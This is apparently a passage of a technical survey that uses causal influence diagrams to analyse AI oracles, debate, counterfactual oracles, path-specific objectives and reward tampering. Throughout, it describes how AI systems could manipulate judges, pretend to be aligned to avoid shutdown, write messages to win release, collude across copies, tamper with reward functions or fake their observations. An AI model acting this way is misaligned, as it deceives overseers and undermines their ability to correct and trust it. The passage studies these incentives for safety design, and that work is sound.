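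The size of the error depends on how strongly the world reacts to the report. For yes-or-no questions, if that reaction is bounded, some scoring rules keep the optimal report as close to honest as one likes. With three or more possible outcomes, provably no rule can do this. In simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Honesty also doesn't determine which prediction an oracle should make when more than one would be honest. The bank's customers would much prefer an honest prediction of 10% to one of 90%, but the quadratic rule scores both equally. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a superhuman oracle would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

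### When a person decides what is correct

Some questions take too long to resolve for developers to wait for a label. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of asking how best to deal with climate change if we want a healthy climate in a hundred years. Developers can instead have a person judge the answer now. The judge's verdict then replaces the world state as a cause of the reward, and the truth affects the reward only through the evidence that reaches the judge.

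If the judge reads the answer before giving a verdict, a path runs from the answer to the reward through the judge's beliefs and the verdict. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the judge's beliefs.

Suppose an oracle is asked whether a company is solvent today. The company is insolvent because of hidden debts, which the oracle has found in the accounts but the judge has not noticed. The oracle can give a bare answer or add an argument. The numbers below (again invented) are the chances that the judge approves.

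| Answer | Judge's opinion left as it was | Judge's opinion after reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Insolvent" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Solvent" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Insolvent", listing the hidden debts | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| "Solvent", with a selection of reassuring figures | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The optimal answer is the last one, and 0.25 of its reward comes from changing the judge's mind, which is manipulation in the ordinary sense. If the judge could spot selective figures and refused to approve such answers, the optimal answer would be the one that lists the debts. More of its reward (0.55) would come from changing the judge's mind, but the judge would end up better informed. The path through the judge's beliefs is the same in both cases, so the graph doesn't show whether the oracle teaches or misleads the judge.

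Now suppose the developers allow only one-word answers, which don't affect the judge's opinion. The oracle no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the judge's beliefs, but it still has an incentive to agree with the judge, so it answers "solvent" because the judge already thinks so. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models trained on user feedback learn to influence their judges or to agree with them.

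### Agreeing with the judge when the judge is wrong

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the incentive to agree with the judge. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, means training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the problem exactly. They call a variable latent for someone who doesn't observe it directly. In one of their examples, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about sunshine, which the reports don't record.

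They define three kinds of answer to a question about a variable Y:

- A truthful answer gives the actual value of Y.
- An honest answer gives the value that the system considers most probable, given what it observes.
- The answer of an evaluation simulator is the value that the evaluator considers most probable.

A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. But Friedl and colleagues prove that a system's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones if its observations are enough to determine the right answer and it is capable enough. Under those conditions, developers who can check answers correctly can reward honesty by rewarding truth.

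An evaluator's predictable mistakes can reward dishonest answers. Suppose a system labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. If the engineer errs at random on one piece in ten, the truth is still the system's best guess about the engineer's verdict, so honesty is still optimal. But if the engineer always passes code with a certain timing bug, the system can learn this mistake. For such code, the honest answer, "incorrect", scores 0 and "correct" scores 1.

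A system is robustly capable if it follows an optimal policy under every change in circumstances. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

The theorem covers only questions about the value of a single variable. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility in which the best policy changes with the circumstances, provided no variable lies both downstream of the decision and upstream of the utility.

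That last condition rules out any path from the answer through the judge's beliefs to the reward. By the path test, the system then has no instrumental control incentive on the judge or anything else except the reward. Theorem 5.1 therefore covers the one-word answers in the solvency example but not the persuasive ones. Even an oracle that can't influence anyone will be dishonest if its judge makes predictable mistakes.

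Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result that gives the paper its title. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only where the evaluator would make mistakes. If the training method does not favor one system over another that does equally well in training, it may produce the simulator.

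The title is stronger than the theorem, which shows that such training can go wrong but not how often it would. The theorem also relies on a strong assumption, indifference, by which Friedl and colleagues mean that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may produce either system. If developers had grounds to think that their algorithm favours honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system instead of only at its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability research for this.

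They also write that their results apply to non-agentic systems, such as the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. If so, an oracle without goals of its own would still have the problem, because the feedback causes it.

### Deception as a side effect

An oracle can leave people badly informed even if its reward doesn't depend on what they think. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adapts a thought experiment of Christiano's in which a diamond has an even chance of being in a vault. An AI system can see the vault, but a human operator can't. The system can either state plainly whether the diamond is there or give its location in coordinates so precise that the operator can't interpret them. It gets a reward of 1 for the coordinates and 0 for the plain statement. The operator reads the answer, guesses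 whether the diamond is there, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess.

The system always gives the coordinates, so the operator learns nothing and guesses correctly half the time, although a plain statement would have made every guess correct.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the system has an incentive to deceive, because the example meets all three conditions in their definition. First, the operator would behave differently if the system followed some worse policy. Second, that difference would disappear if the operator could see into the vault. Third, an operator who could see into the vault would guess differently from the actual one.

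But no arrow leads from the operator's guess to the system's reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the guess. Ward and colleagues call this deception a side effect and propose distinguishing it from deception that results from a control incentive. "Deception" is also too strong a word, since the operator ends up ignorant rather than misled. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of their definition is both a strength and a weakness.

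In another example, a human overseer decides whether to shut an AI system down. The system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and the overseer can't tell which. An unaligned system loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. It also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it is shut down. If the overseer shuts down systems that don't help, the unaligned one gets 9 for helping and −9 for refusing, so it helps. Here the path does run through the overseer's decision to the system's reward, so the unaligned system gains by pretending to be aligned.

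The obvious remedy in the vault example is to reward the system when the operator guesses correctly. This puts the operator's beliefs on the path to the reward, which gives the system an instrumental control incentive on them. The incentive is harmless if someone opens the vault and checks the guess, because the system then gains only by giving the operator a true belief. If the reward depends on whether the operator feels well informed, the system can gain from any convincing answer, even a false one.

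### Two oracles and one judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed debate for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. Two question-answering systems each propose an answer and then argue over which is better. A human judge decides which system was more convincing, and only the winner gets the reward.

The diagram has nodes for the question, each statement by each system, the judgment and each system's reward. The judgment determines both rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* points out that nobody has to wait to see how an answer works out before giving the reward. The future climate is therefore not on any path to the reward, so neither system gains by making its own prediction come true.

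Debate keeps the path through the judge and depends on it. Each system's statements affect its reward through the judgment, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the judgment for both systems. The statements can also affect the reward through the opponent's replies, so a system may gain by provoking a weak one.

Debate gives the two oracles opposing incentives. In the solvency example, a single oracle did best by selecting reassuring figures. In a debate, its opponent would earn the reward by pointing out the hidden debts, so selective figures would win only if the judge still found them more convincing after hearing about the debts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* accordingly does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct, and describes debate as a powerful way for the user to find holes in a proposed answer.

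## Can an oracle be built without these incentives?

Debate keeps the path from an oracle's answer through the judge to its reward, and relies on an opponent to limit the harm. Other designs aim to remove such paths, or to score the oracle so that it gains nothing by using them.

The best-known design is Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the maximum possible reward. An ordinary oracle would always give such an answer. Operators could prevent the release by switching the oracle off before anybody read its answer, but then a good answer would earn it no more than a bad one.

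### Rewarding the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong's solution uses a coin, and each question goes through four steps.

1. The oracle receives the question and writes an answer.
2. A biased coin selects one of two modes, which Everitt and colleagues call read mode and reward mode.
3. In read mode, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the answer.
4. In reward mode, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the reward.

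The oracle must not be able to detect which mode it is in when it answers. If it could detect read mode, where every answer earns 0, it would have no incentive to give a good answer.

In the company example, the company fails with probability 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast. In reward mode, "survive" therefore has an expected reward of 0.7 and "fail" has 0.3, while in read mode both earn 0. If the coin selects reward mode for one question in a hundred, the overall expected rewards are 0.007 and 0.003. Making reward mode rarer shrinks both by the same factor, so the oracle still answers "survive", whereas the ordinary oracle answered "fail" and helped cause the company to fail.

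For questions with numerical answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise. The best answer is E[F | I = 1], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect F, so the scoring rule again rewards honesty.

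One test of the design used 26 fictional companies whose profits, without a forecast, range from 0 to 25. If people read a forecast, the actual profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so the forecast is partly self-confirming. A small neural network learned only from the unread forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if people read the prediction. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true after people had read it.

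### What happens if unread answers leak

Suppose the answer leaks with probability q in reward mode, early enough for investors to react. The expected reward is then 0.7 + 0.1q for answering "survive" and 0.3 + 0.6q for answering "fail".

Any leak brings back the instrumental control incentive. If the oracle answers "survive" but the company fares as it would have after "fail", the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.6q instead of 0.7 + 0.1q, and these differ for every q above zero. But the oracle switches to "fail" only if q is above 0.8. When q is between zero and 0.8, the oracle has the incentive but gives the same answer as an oracle without it.

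The margin is this wide because the company was fairly likely to survive. If the company failed 48% of the time without a forecast, the oracle would switch at a leak rate of about 0.29.

The margin also depends on a ceiling on the reward. Suppose the oracle can write free text, and one message would persuade any reader to hand over control of the reward, which would give the oracle a reward of R. The message earns nothing if nobody reads it. Its expected reward is higher than that of "survive" if q, the probability that the answer leaks, is above 0.7/(R − 0.1). If R is 1, the most that a correct forecast can earn, the answer would have to leak 78% of the time. If R is 1,000, one leak in about 1,400 answers is enough.

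### Three drawings of the same oracle

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues drew a separate diagram for each mode. In read mode the reward is always 0, so they removed the arrows into the reward node. In reward mode they removed the arrow from the answer to the world state. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world state to the reward, so the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the world state in either mode. The world state still has value of control in reward mode, because deciding the company's fate would raise the oracle's expected reward from 0.7 to 1.

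*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* instead uses a twin network, a single diagram that contains both the actual world, where people read the answer, and a counterfactual world where they don't. Whatever the answer can't affect, such as the company's debts, is the same in both. The answer influences the actual world, but only the counterfactual world influences the reward, so the oracle would gain nothing even from full control of the actual company.

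A twin network describes the objective but doesn't provide a way to train for it, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a company if a forecast that people read had gone unread. The coin makes training possible by choosing at random which companies' forecasts go unread, so the results of those companies fairly represent how companies perform when nobody reads their forecasts.

A third option is to put the coin into a single diagram as a chance node. The coin needs an arrow to the world state, because it determines whether people read the answer, and an arrow to the reward, because it determines whether the answer counts. The diagram must also keep the arrow from answer to world state for read mode and the arrow from world state to reward for reward mode. These last two arrows form a path from the answer through the world state to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental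 control incentive on the world state.

A counterfactual oracle without leaks doesn't have this incentive, because the world never affects its reward when its answer affects the world. But an arrow in a causal influence diagram can't be present only when the coin lands heads, so only the probabilities show that each mode cuts one of the two arrows.

| Drawing | Variable | Admits value of control | Admits an instrumental control incentive |
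|---|---|---|---|
| Separate diagram for read mode | World state | No | No |
| Separate diagram for reward mode | World state | Yes | No |
| Twin network | Actual world state | No | No |
| Twin network | Counterfactual world state | Yes | No |
| Single diagram with the coin | World state | Yes | Yes |

The graph in the last row also describes an oracle whose unread answers sometimes leak. That oracle does have the incentive, so the result is more than a false alarm. The other two graphs rule out the incentive by assuming that nothing leaks.

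*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that doesn't need the coin. The oracle learns a model of the world, then edits the model so that people always see a blank screen instead of the answer. It finds the answer that scores best in the edited model and displays it in the real world. People can then read every answer, but the oracle has to predict how they behave after a blank screen, which its records never contain. Holtman suggests using cases where people received an answer to a different question, which told them equally little about the current one. Armstrong's coin avoids this problem by producing real cases in which nobody read the answer.

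### Attacks on the scoring machine

In reward mode, the arrow from answer to reward has to stay, or the oracle would have no reason to be right. But a physical machine turns the answer into a reward. If we add a node for the machine's state, a path runs from the answer through that node to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the machine's state. For example, if the machine's program is badly written, an answer could contain code that makes the machine record full marks.

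Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument assumes that nobody can manipulate the scoring system. Designers can make this plausible by keeping that system very simple. If an answer has to be a single number and the outcome comes from a source chosen in advance, the program only has to square the difference between the answer and the outcome. This leaves little for an attacker to exploit, but it also excludes many questions that people would like to ask. The operators also can't catch an attack by reading the answers, because nobody may look at them in reward mode.

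### Repeated questions and several oracles

People who don't get an answer from an oracle may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke say these people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Holtman's version has the same problem if people in the edited model routinely consult another oracle when the screen is blank.

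Suppose that when one oracle's answer goes unread, investors get an answer from another oracle with probability r. If the other oracle says "fail", the company fails with probability 0.3 + 0.6r, which is more than half if r is above one third. The first oracle's best answer is then also "fail". Every oracle can end up forecasting failure because the others do, and whichever forecast people read makes failure more likely. If the others say "survive", the probability of failure is 0.3 − 0.1r, and "survive" is the best answer. Both patterns are stable in the sense used for performative prediction.

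Each of these oracles can earn a reward only when nobody reads its own answer, so none has an instrumental control incentive on the company, but the self-fulfilling prediction still returns.

The problem gets worse if the oracles are copies of one system, because training then chooses a single policy for all of them. If the training method compares policies by their average reward across the copies, "fail" earns 0.3 + 0.6r and "survive" earns 0.7 + 0.1r. These are the formulas for a leak with r in place of q, so training selects "fail" if r is above 0.8. If two copies answer every question and each has its own coin that selects reward mode one time in a hundred, r is 0.99. The causal path runs from the shared policy, through the copy whose answer people read, to the other copy's reward.

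One remedy is to use a single coin for all the oracles, so that people can read either every answer to a question or none. This requires everyone who runs such an oracle to cooperate, including competitors. Another is to keep separate coins and give rewards only when they all select reward mode. If each of two coins selects reward mode one time in a hundred, both do so once in 10,000 questions, which leaves the oracles very little to learn from.

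A more speculative worry is that oracles built separately might cooperate if they reason alike. Each might write a message that persuades its readers to reward every oracle, expecting the others to do the same. The message wouldn't help the oracle that wrote it, which has already received a reward of 0, but it could help another whose answer hasn't been scored yet. The path test doesn't detect this, because an oracle's own answer never affects its own reward. Whether a system would cooperate in this way depends on how it reasons about others like itself. Using one coin for all the oracles would remove the most direct opportunity, since no oracle's message would be read while another was waiting for its reward.

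### Answers that stop being true

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the answer may be wrong by the time anyone acts on it. Holtman points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to prevent what was predicted. A forecast of the epidemic we would have without a warning is useful even if the warning then stops the epidemic.

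The design works less well for questions about what to do, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. If the doctors give the treatment only when the oracle recommends it, they never give it in reward mode. The scoring machine then has no result to compare with the answer, unless somebody tests the treatment on those occasions too.

An alternative is to ask the oracle for conditional predictions, which forecast what would happen after each action the reader might take. These forecasts no longer influence the outcome of a given action, but they can influence which action the reader chooses.

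Suppose the company's survival depends largely on one investor. If the investor stays, the company fails with probability 0.2, and if the investor pulls out, it fails with probability 0.9. The investor wants the company to survive and asks an oracle for both probabilities. After the investor acts, the oracle receives a quadratic score for its forecast about the chosen action. If it reports both probabilities honestly, the investor stays and the oracle's expected score is 0.68. If it claims that the company would fail with probability 0.95 even if the investor stayed, the investor pulls out. The false forecast is then never tested, and the oracle's honest forecast for pulling out has an expected score of 0.82.

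### Setting predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) starts from a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm about a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and making their scores zero-sum. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. An action that makes the outcome easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering people towards it. The decision-maker uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action.

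If both forecasters are honest about the company, each has a net score of 0. If one claims that the company would probably fail even if the investor stayed, the investor relies on the other's forecast of a 20% risk and stays. The dishonest forecaster then loses by 1.125 on average. It could get the investor to pull out by claiming that pulling out would cut the risk of failure to 10%, but would then lose by 1.28.

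Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone (an equilibrium), the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about that action. The forecasters can't profit as a group by lying together, because their scores always add up to zero. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this result, so designers are unlikely to get it by accident.

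In a causal influence diagram, each forecast still affects the investor's choice, the company's fate and both scores. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the choice and on the company. When both forecasters report honestly about every action, neither has that incentive, because the difference between their scores is 0 whatever the investor does. As with the coin, the incentive is absent because of numerical values that the graph doesn't show.

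Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training accounted for how a forecast affected the decision. A forecaster trained alone became more accurate about the actions it induced users to choose but less accurate across all actions, and its users' results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and users' results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a forecaster had already learned. The version that compared two different predictions from the same model worked faster than simply removing the incentive.

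The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The method also worked in the simulation when the two predictions differed, but only in a toy environment. The list of actions can also be too coarse. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't say which dish they would order. A forecaster could still predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal, and so influence them to order something cheap.

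*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a model of expert prediction that includes audits. Strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation here too, but Chan finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages it.

### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits them to a fixed list. The operators include only answers that they know or strongly suspect are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no".

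An oracle that can only say "fail" or "survive" is already a low-bandwidth oracle. One word is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it, but it can be enough to bring down a company. Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers limits the damage it can do, but its answer still affects its reward through the world state, so the diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the questions too. The best questions are about outcomes that don't depend on whether people know the answer. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The company question doesn't meet this condition, because "survive" is the best answer if the oracle gives none, but "fail" is best if it does answer. With the milder panic, where "fail" raises the chance of failure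 only to 0.75, the question meets the condition. The oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, although it still has the incentive.

The worst questions are those whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely. For example, asking which stock will do best next week is risky because a trusted recommendation can push up the price.

In return, people can act on the answers and judge the results themselves, so they don't have to define success in advance. Suppose they want to know which of several research projects to fund. They can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

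The operators must make each reward depend only on the current answer, or the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, and they split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles. If they can check the result only after combining both halves, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding one oracle's part before starting the other.

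### Leaving a path out of the objective

The counterfactual oracle earns reward for matching the outcome but not for changing it. One can therefore see its objective as path-specific, meaning that it counts only the effects that travel along certain paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method for systems that take many actions.

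They call a variable delicate if the value it should have is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. A share price can be another, because moving it on purpose may be illegal.

To apply the method, the designer chooses a default action and estimates what the delicate variable would be if the system took it. The system then scores every possible action as if the variable had that value. Write a for an action, ā for the default and Z_ā for the value of the delicate variable after the default. The system maximises the expected value of

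U(a, Z_ā)

The system has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable because Z_ā doesn't depend on a. But the choice of default can determine what the system does, as the company example shows.

| Default answer | Chance of failure used for scoring | "Survive" earns | "Fail" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Survive" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "Fail" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

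If the default is silence, this is the counterfactual oracle. If the default is "fail", the oracle predicts failure and helps cause it, even though it has no incentive to do so.

Operators can observe the default case for a single question by keeping the answer secret. But a recommender's designer can't see what users would have clicked if their opinions hadn't changed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how opinions normally change, or holding opinions fixed at their current value.

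In the first test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by the long route and 10 by the short route, but a person blocks the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route, while an agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed and takes the long route.

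In a second version, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. When that happens, it takes the short route because the path is clear. A path-specific objective therefore doesn't make an agent avoid every change to the delicate variable or undo past changes. With a penalty of 11 for pushing, the agent that makes random moves averages 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

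The other test simulates recommenders whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten training steps, the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours those that make their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used in this selection so that it no longer rewarded shifts in taste. Users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

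### Influence without an incentive

A system can thus keep influencing a variable after its designers have removed the incentive to do so. Path-specific objectives therefore need the delicate variable to withstand unintended influence, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. A reward program on a protected computer might be stable, and so might political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. But Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable. In one of their examples it would not be, because the posts that a user finds most interesting may also be the ones that radicalise them.

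They also mention an objection by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman that a system may systematically influence a delicate variable if that variable carries information about the utility. Suppose users who become polarised always pick up a certain slang. A recommender's designers hold opinions fixed in its objective, but not vocabulary. The recommender can't determine from the data whether the opinions or the slang make people click. If its model attributes the clicks to the slang, it will keep showing the posts that polarise people. Treating vocabulary as delicate too would fix this case, but the designers would have to find every such variable. Holtman similarly warns that designers who cleanly remove one incentive soon notice others that arise indirectly.

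The counterfactual oracle's remaining influence can do more harm than the incentive would have. In one version of the company example, a warning brings a rescue and a reassuring forecast makes the managers careless. An ordinary oracle scored on accuracy predicts "fail", so the company is rescued and usually survives. The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one saw a forecast. The chance of failure would then be 0.3, so it answers "survive". When the managers read this answer, the company fails nine times in ten, even though the oracle has no incentive to harm it.

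## What do the diagrams show for genies, sovereigns and tools?

An oracle makes one decision per question, whereas genies and sovereigns take many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next one. The diagrams for genies and sovereigns start from the diagram of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

### Acting over several steps

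In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw this diagram with three time steps. Each step has a world state and a reward, and the system chooses an action between one state and the next.

- State → action. The system sees the present state when it acts.
- State → next state and action → next state. What happens next depends on how things stand and on what the system does.
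- State → reward. Each state earns a reward, and the system maximises the total.

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on every state after the first, as in *MONA*'s analysis of ordinary reinforcement learning, but none on the first state, which already existed when the system first acted.

How much a designer can learn from this depends on what the state contains. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of dirt and furniture. For a system that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the whole universe as the state. An incentive on "the later state" could then concern anything, including the people nearby. To find out what it concerns, the designer has to add separate nodes for the parts of the world that matter.

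### When the reward function is part of the world

One such part is the program that computes the reward. It usually runs on a computer near the system, and a capable system might be able to change it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this implemented reward function from the intended one, which would reward the system for doing the task people want done.

The diagram has a separate node for the implemented reward function at each time step. An arrow runs from each action to the next version of the function, and another from each version to the reward it computes. The first action can therefore affect the second reward through the second version of the function. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the function, so the system may get more reward by changing this function than by doing its task.

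Animals can do something similar. In experiments published in 1954, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre could press a button to stimulate it. They soon became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two stored numbers set how many points it gets for each rock and each diamond there. People want diamonds, but the numbers start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by stepping on that number's square.

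With one diamond, two rocks and room for all three in the goal area, an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives will set both numbers to +1 and bring in everything, earning 3 points per step. The intended function would score that result at −1.

### Scoring plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent simulates what would happen under each plan and scores every simulated state with the reward function it has now. Write S₂ and S₃ for the later states and Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ for the successive versions of the function. Instead of

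R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃)

the agent now maximises

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁)

Later versions of the function no longer affect the agent's score directly, so the agent gains nothing by setting both numbers to +1. But the function still determines what the agent will do later. A path runs from the first action through the second version of the function to the second action, then through the third state to the score. An agent that anticipates this gains by making sure its later actions serve its present goal. In the gridworld, it stays away from the user, keeps the faulty numbers and collects rocks.

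Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores such changes. It chooses each action as if all its later actions would follow the present function, which removes the remaining path. Its route takes it past the user, who corrects the numbers, and it then collects the diamond. It doesn't avoid the user or change the numbers itself.

| Agent | What it does | Points per step it receives | Points by the intended function |
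|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward arrives | Sets both numbers to +1, brings in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user, brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current function, ignores changes | Passes the user, brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that receives the fewest points is the only one that does the intended task.

The two agents that use their current reward function differ only in the policy they assume for their later actions. To apply the path test, analysts fix that policy in advance, a method that Everitt and colleagues mention in *Agent Incentives*. The path through the later reward function exists if the fixed policy follows that function, but not if it follows the present one.

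Removing the incentive also requires two assumptions about the world. The first is that nobody else reacts to the reward function. If others can inspect it, an agent may gain by rewriting its own goals to convince them that it will cooperate. The second is that the function scores only the state of the world, not which function is in place. An agent that anticipates changes to the function might also alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction. A third condition is needed to rule this out, so that the agent's only incentive is to preserve the function.

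An agent that ignores changes to its reward function will let people correct that function, but ignoring changes isn't always better, because an agent that anticipates them will protect the function from accidents. The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent results. Analyses of how agents learn when people override their actions suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm, may naturally produce agents that ignore changes, and that some variants of another algorithm, SARSA, may produce agents that anticipate them.

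### Human feedback and false observations

Many reward functions come from human feedback. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* includes a diagram of reward modelling, in which people give feedback on what the system has done and a model trained on that feedback computes the rewards. A path runs from the system's actions through the feedback to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, as does the diagram for an oracle with a human judge.

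The diagram for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the same elements but connects them differently. The reward depends directly on what the person wants, which the system can't observe. The person's behaviour is feedback that only provides evidence about this. The system never observes its rewards and may remain uncertain about them to the end. Everitt and colleagues classify this as direct learning of the intended reward function. If the feedback has no other effect on the world, every path from it to a reward passes through the system's later actions. The system then gains from influencing the feedback only if doing so gives it more information about what the person wants.

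That incentive is usually welcome, but it could also lead a system to interrogate people forcefully. Direct learning relies on the designers' assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. The system can't correct these assumptions from experience, because it never observes the intended rewards. If they are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

Another method resembles the counterfactual oracle. The system predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and it maximises that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The system predicts that the user would then have set the numbers to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. However, it may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

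A system can also falsify what it sees without changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds over its view. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares and then walking to the goal area. The agent has less incentive to do this if it needs the same view to find its way, and more if the reward function uses a separate camera.

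One remedy is to compute rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens still has the information to work out where the diamonds are. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The program that forms those beliefs can also change, so the diagram needs a node for it, and an agent that anticipates such changes may have an incentive to preserve that program.

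### Genies and the next command

Everitt and his co-authors don't label any diagram as a genie or a sovereign, but both designs follow from the same diagram once it includes commands. We can treat a whole job as one action and assume that a fixed measurement determines whether the genie has carried out its command.

- First command → first action. The genie knows what it has to do.
- First action → resulting state. The job changes the world.
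- First command → first score and resulting state → first score. Success depends on what somebody ordered and on what happened.
- Resulting state → second command. What people ask for next depends on how things stand.
- Second command → second action and second command → second score. The pattern then repeats.

If the genie's utility is the first score alone, no path from its first action to that utility passes through the second command. The genie therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the second command, even though its first action affects it. If its utility is the sum of both scores, a path runs from the first action through the resulting state and the second command to the second score.

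Suppose a genie looks after a company's website, and its owner tells it to repair a broken page. After a proper repair, the owner moves on to something harder. A quick patch soon fails, so the owner asks for the same repair again. (The numbers are invented.)

| Method | Chance of success now | Next command | Chance of success at the next command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper repair | 0.95 | Build a booking system | 0.5 |
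| Quick patch | 0.9 | Repair the page again | 0.9 |

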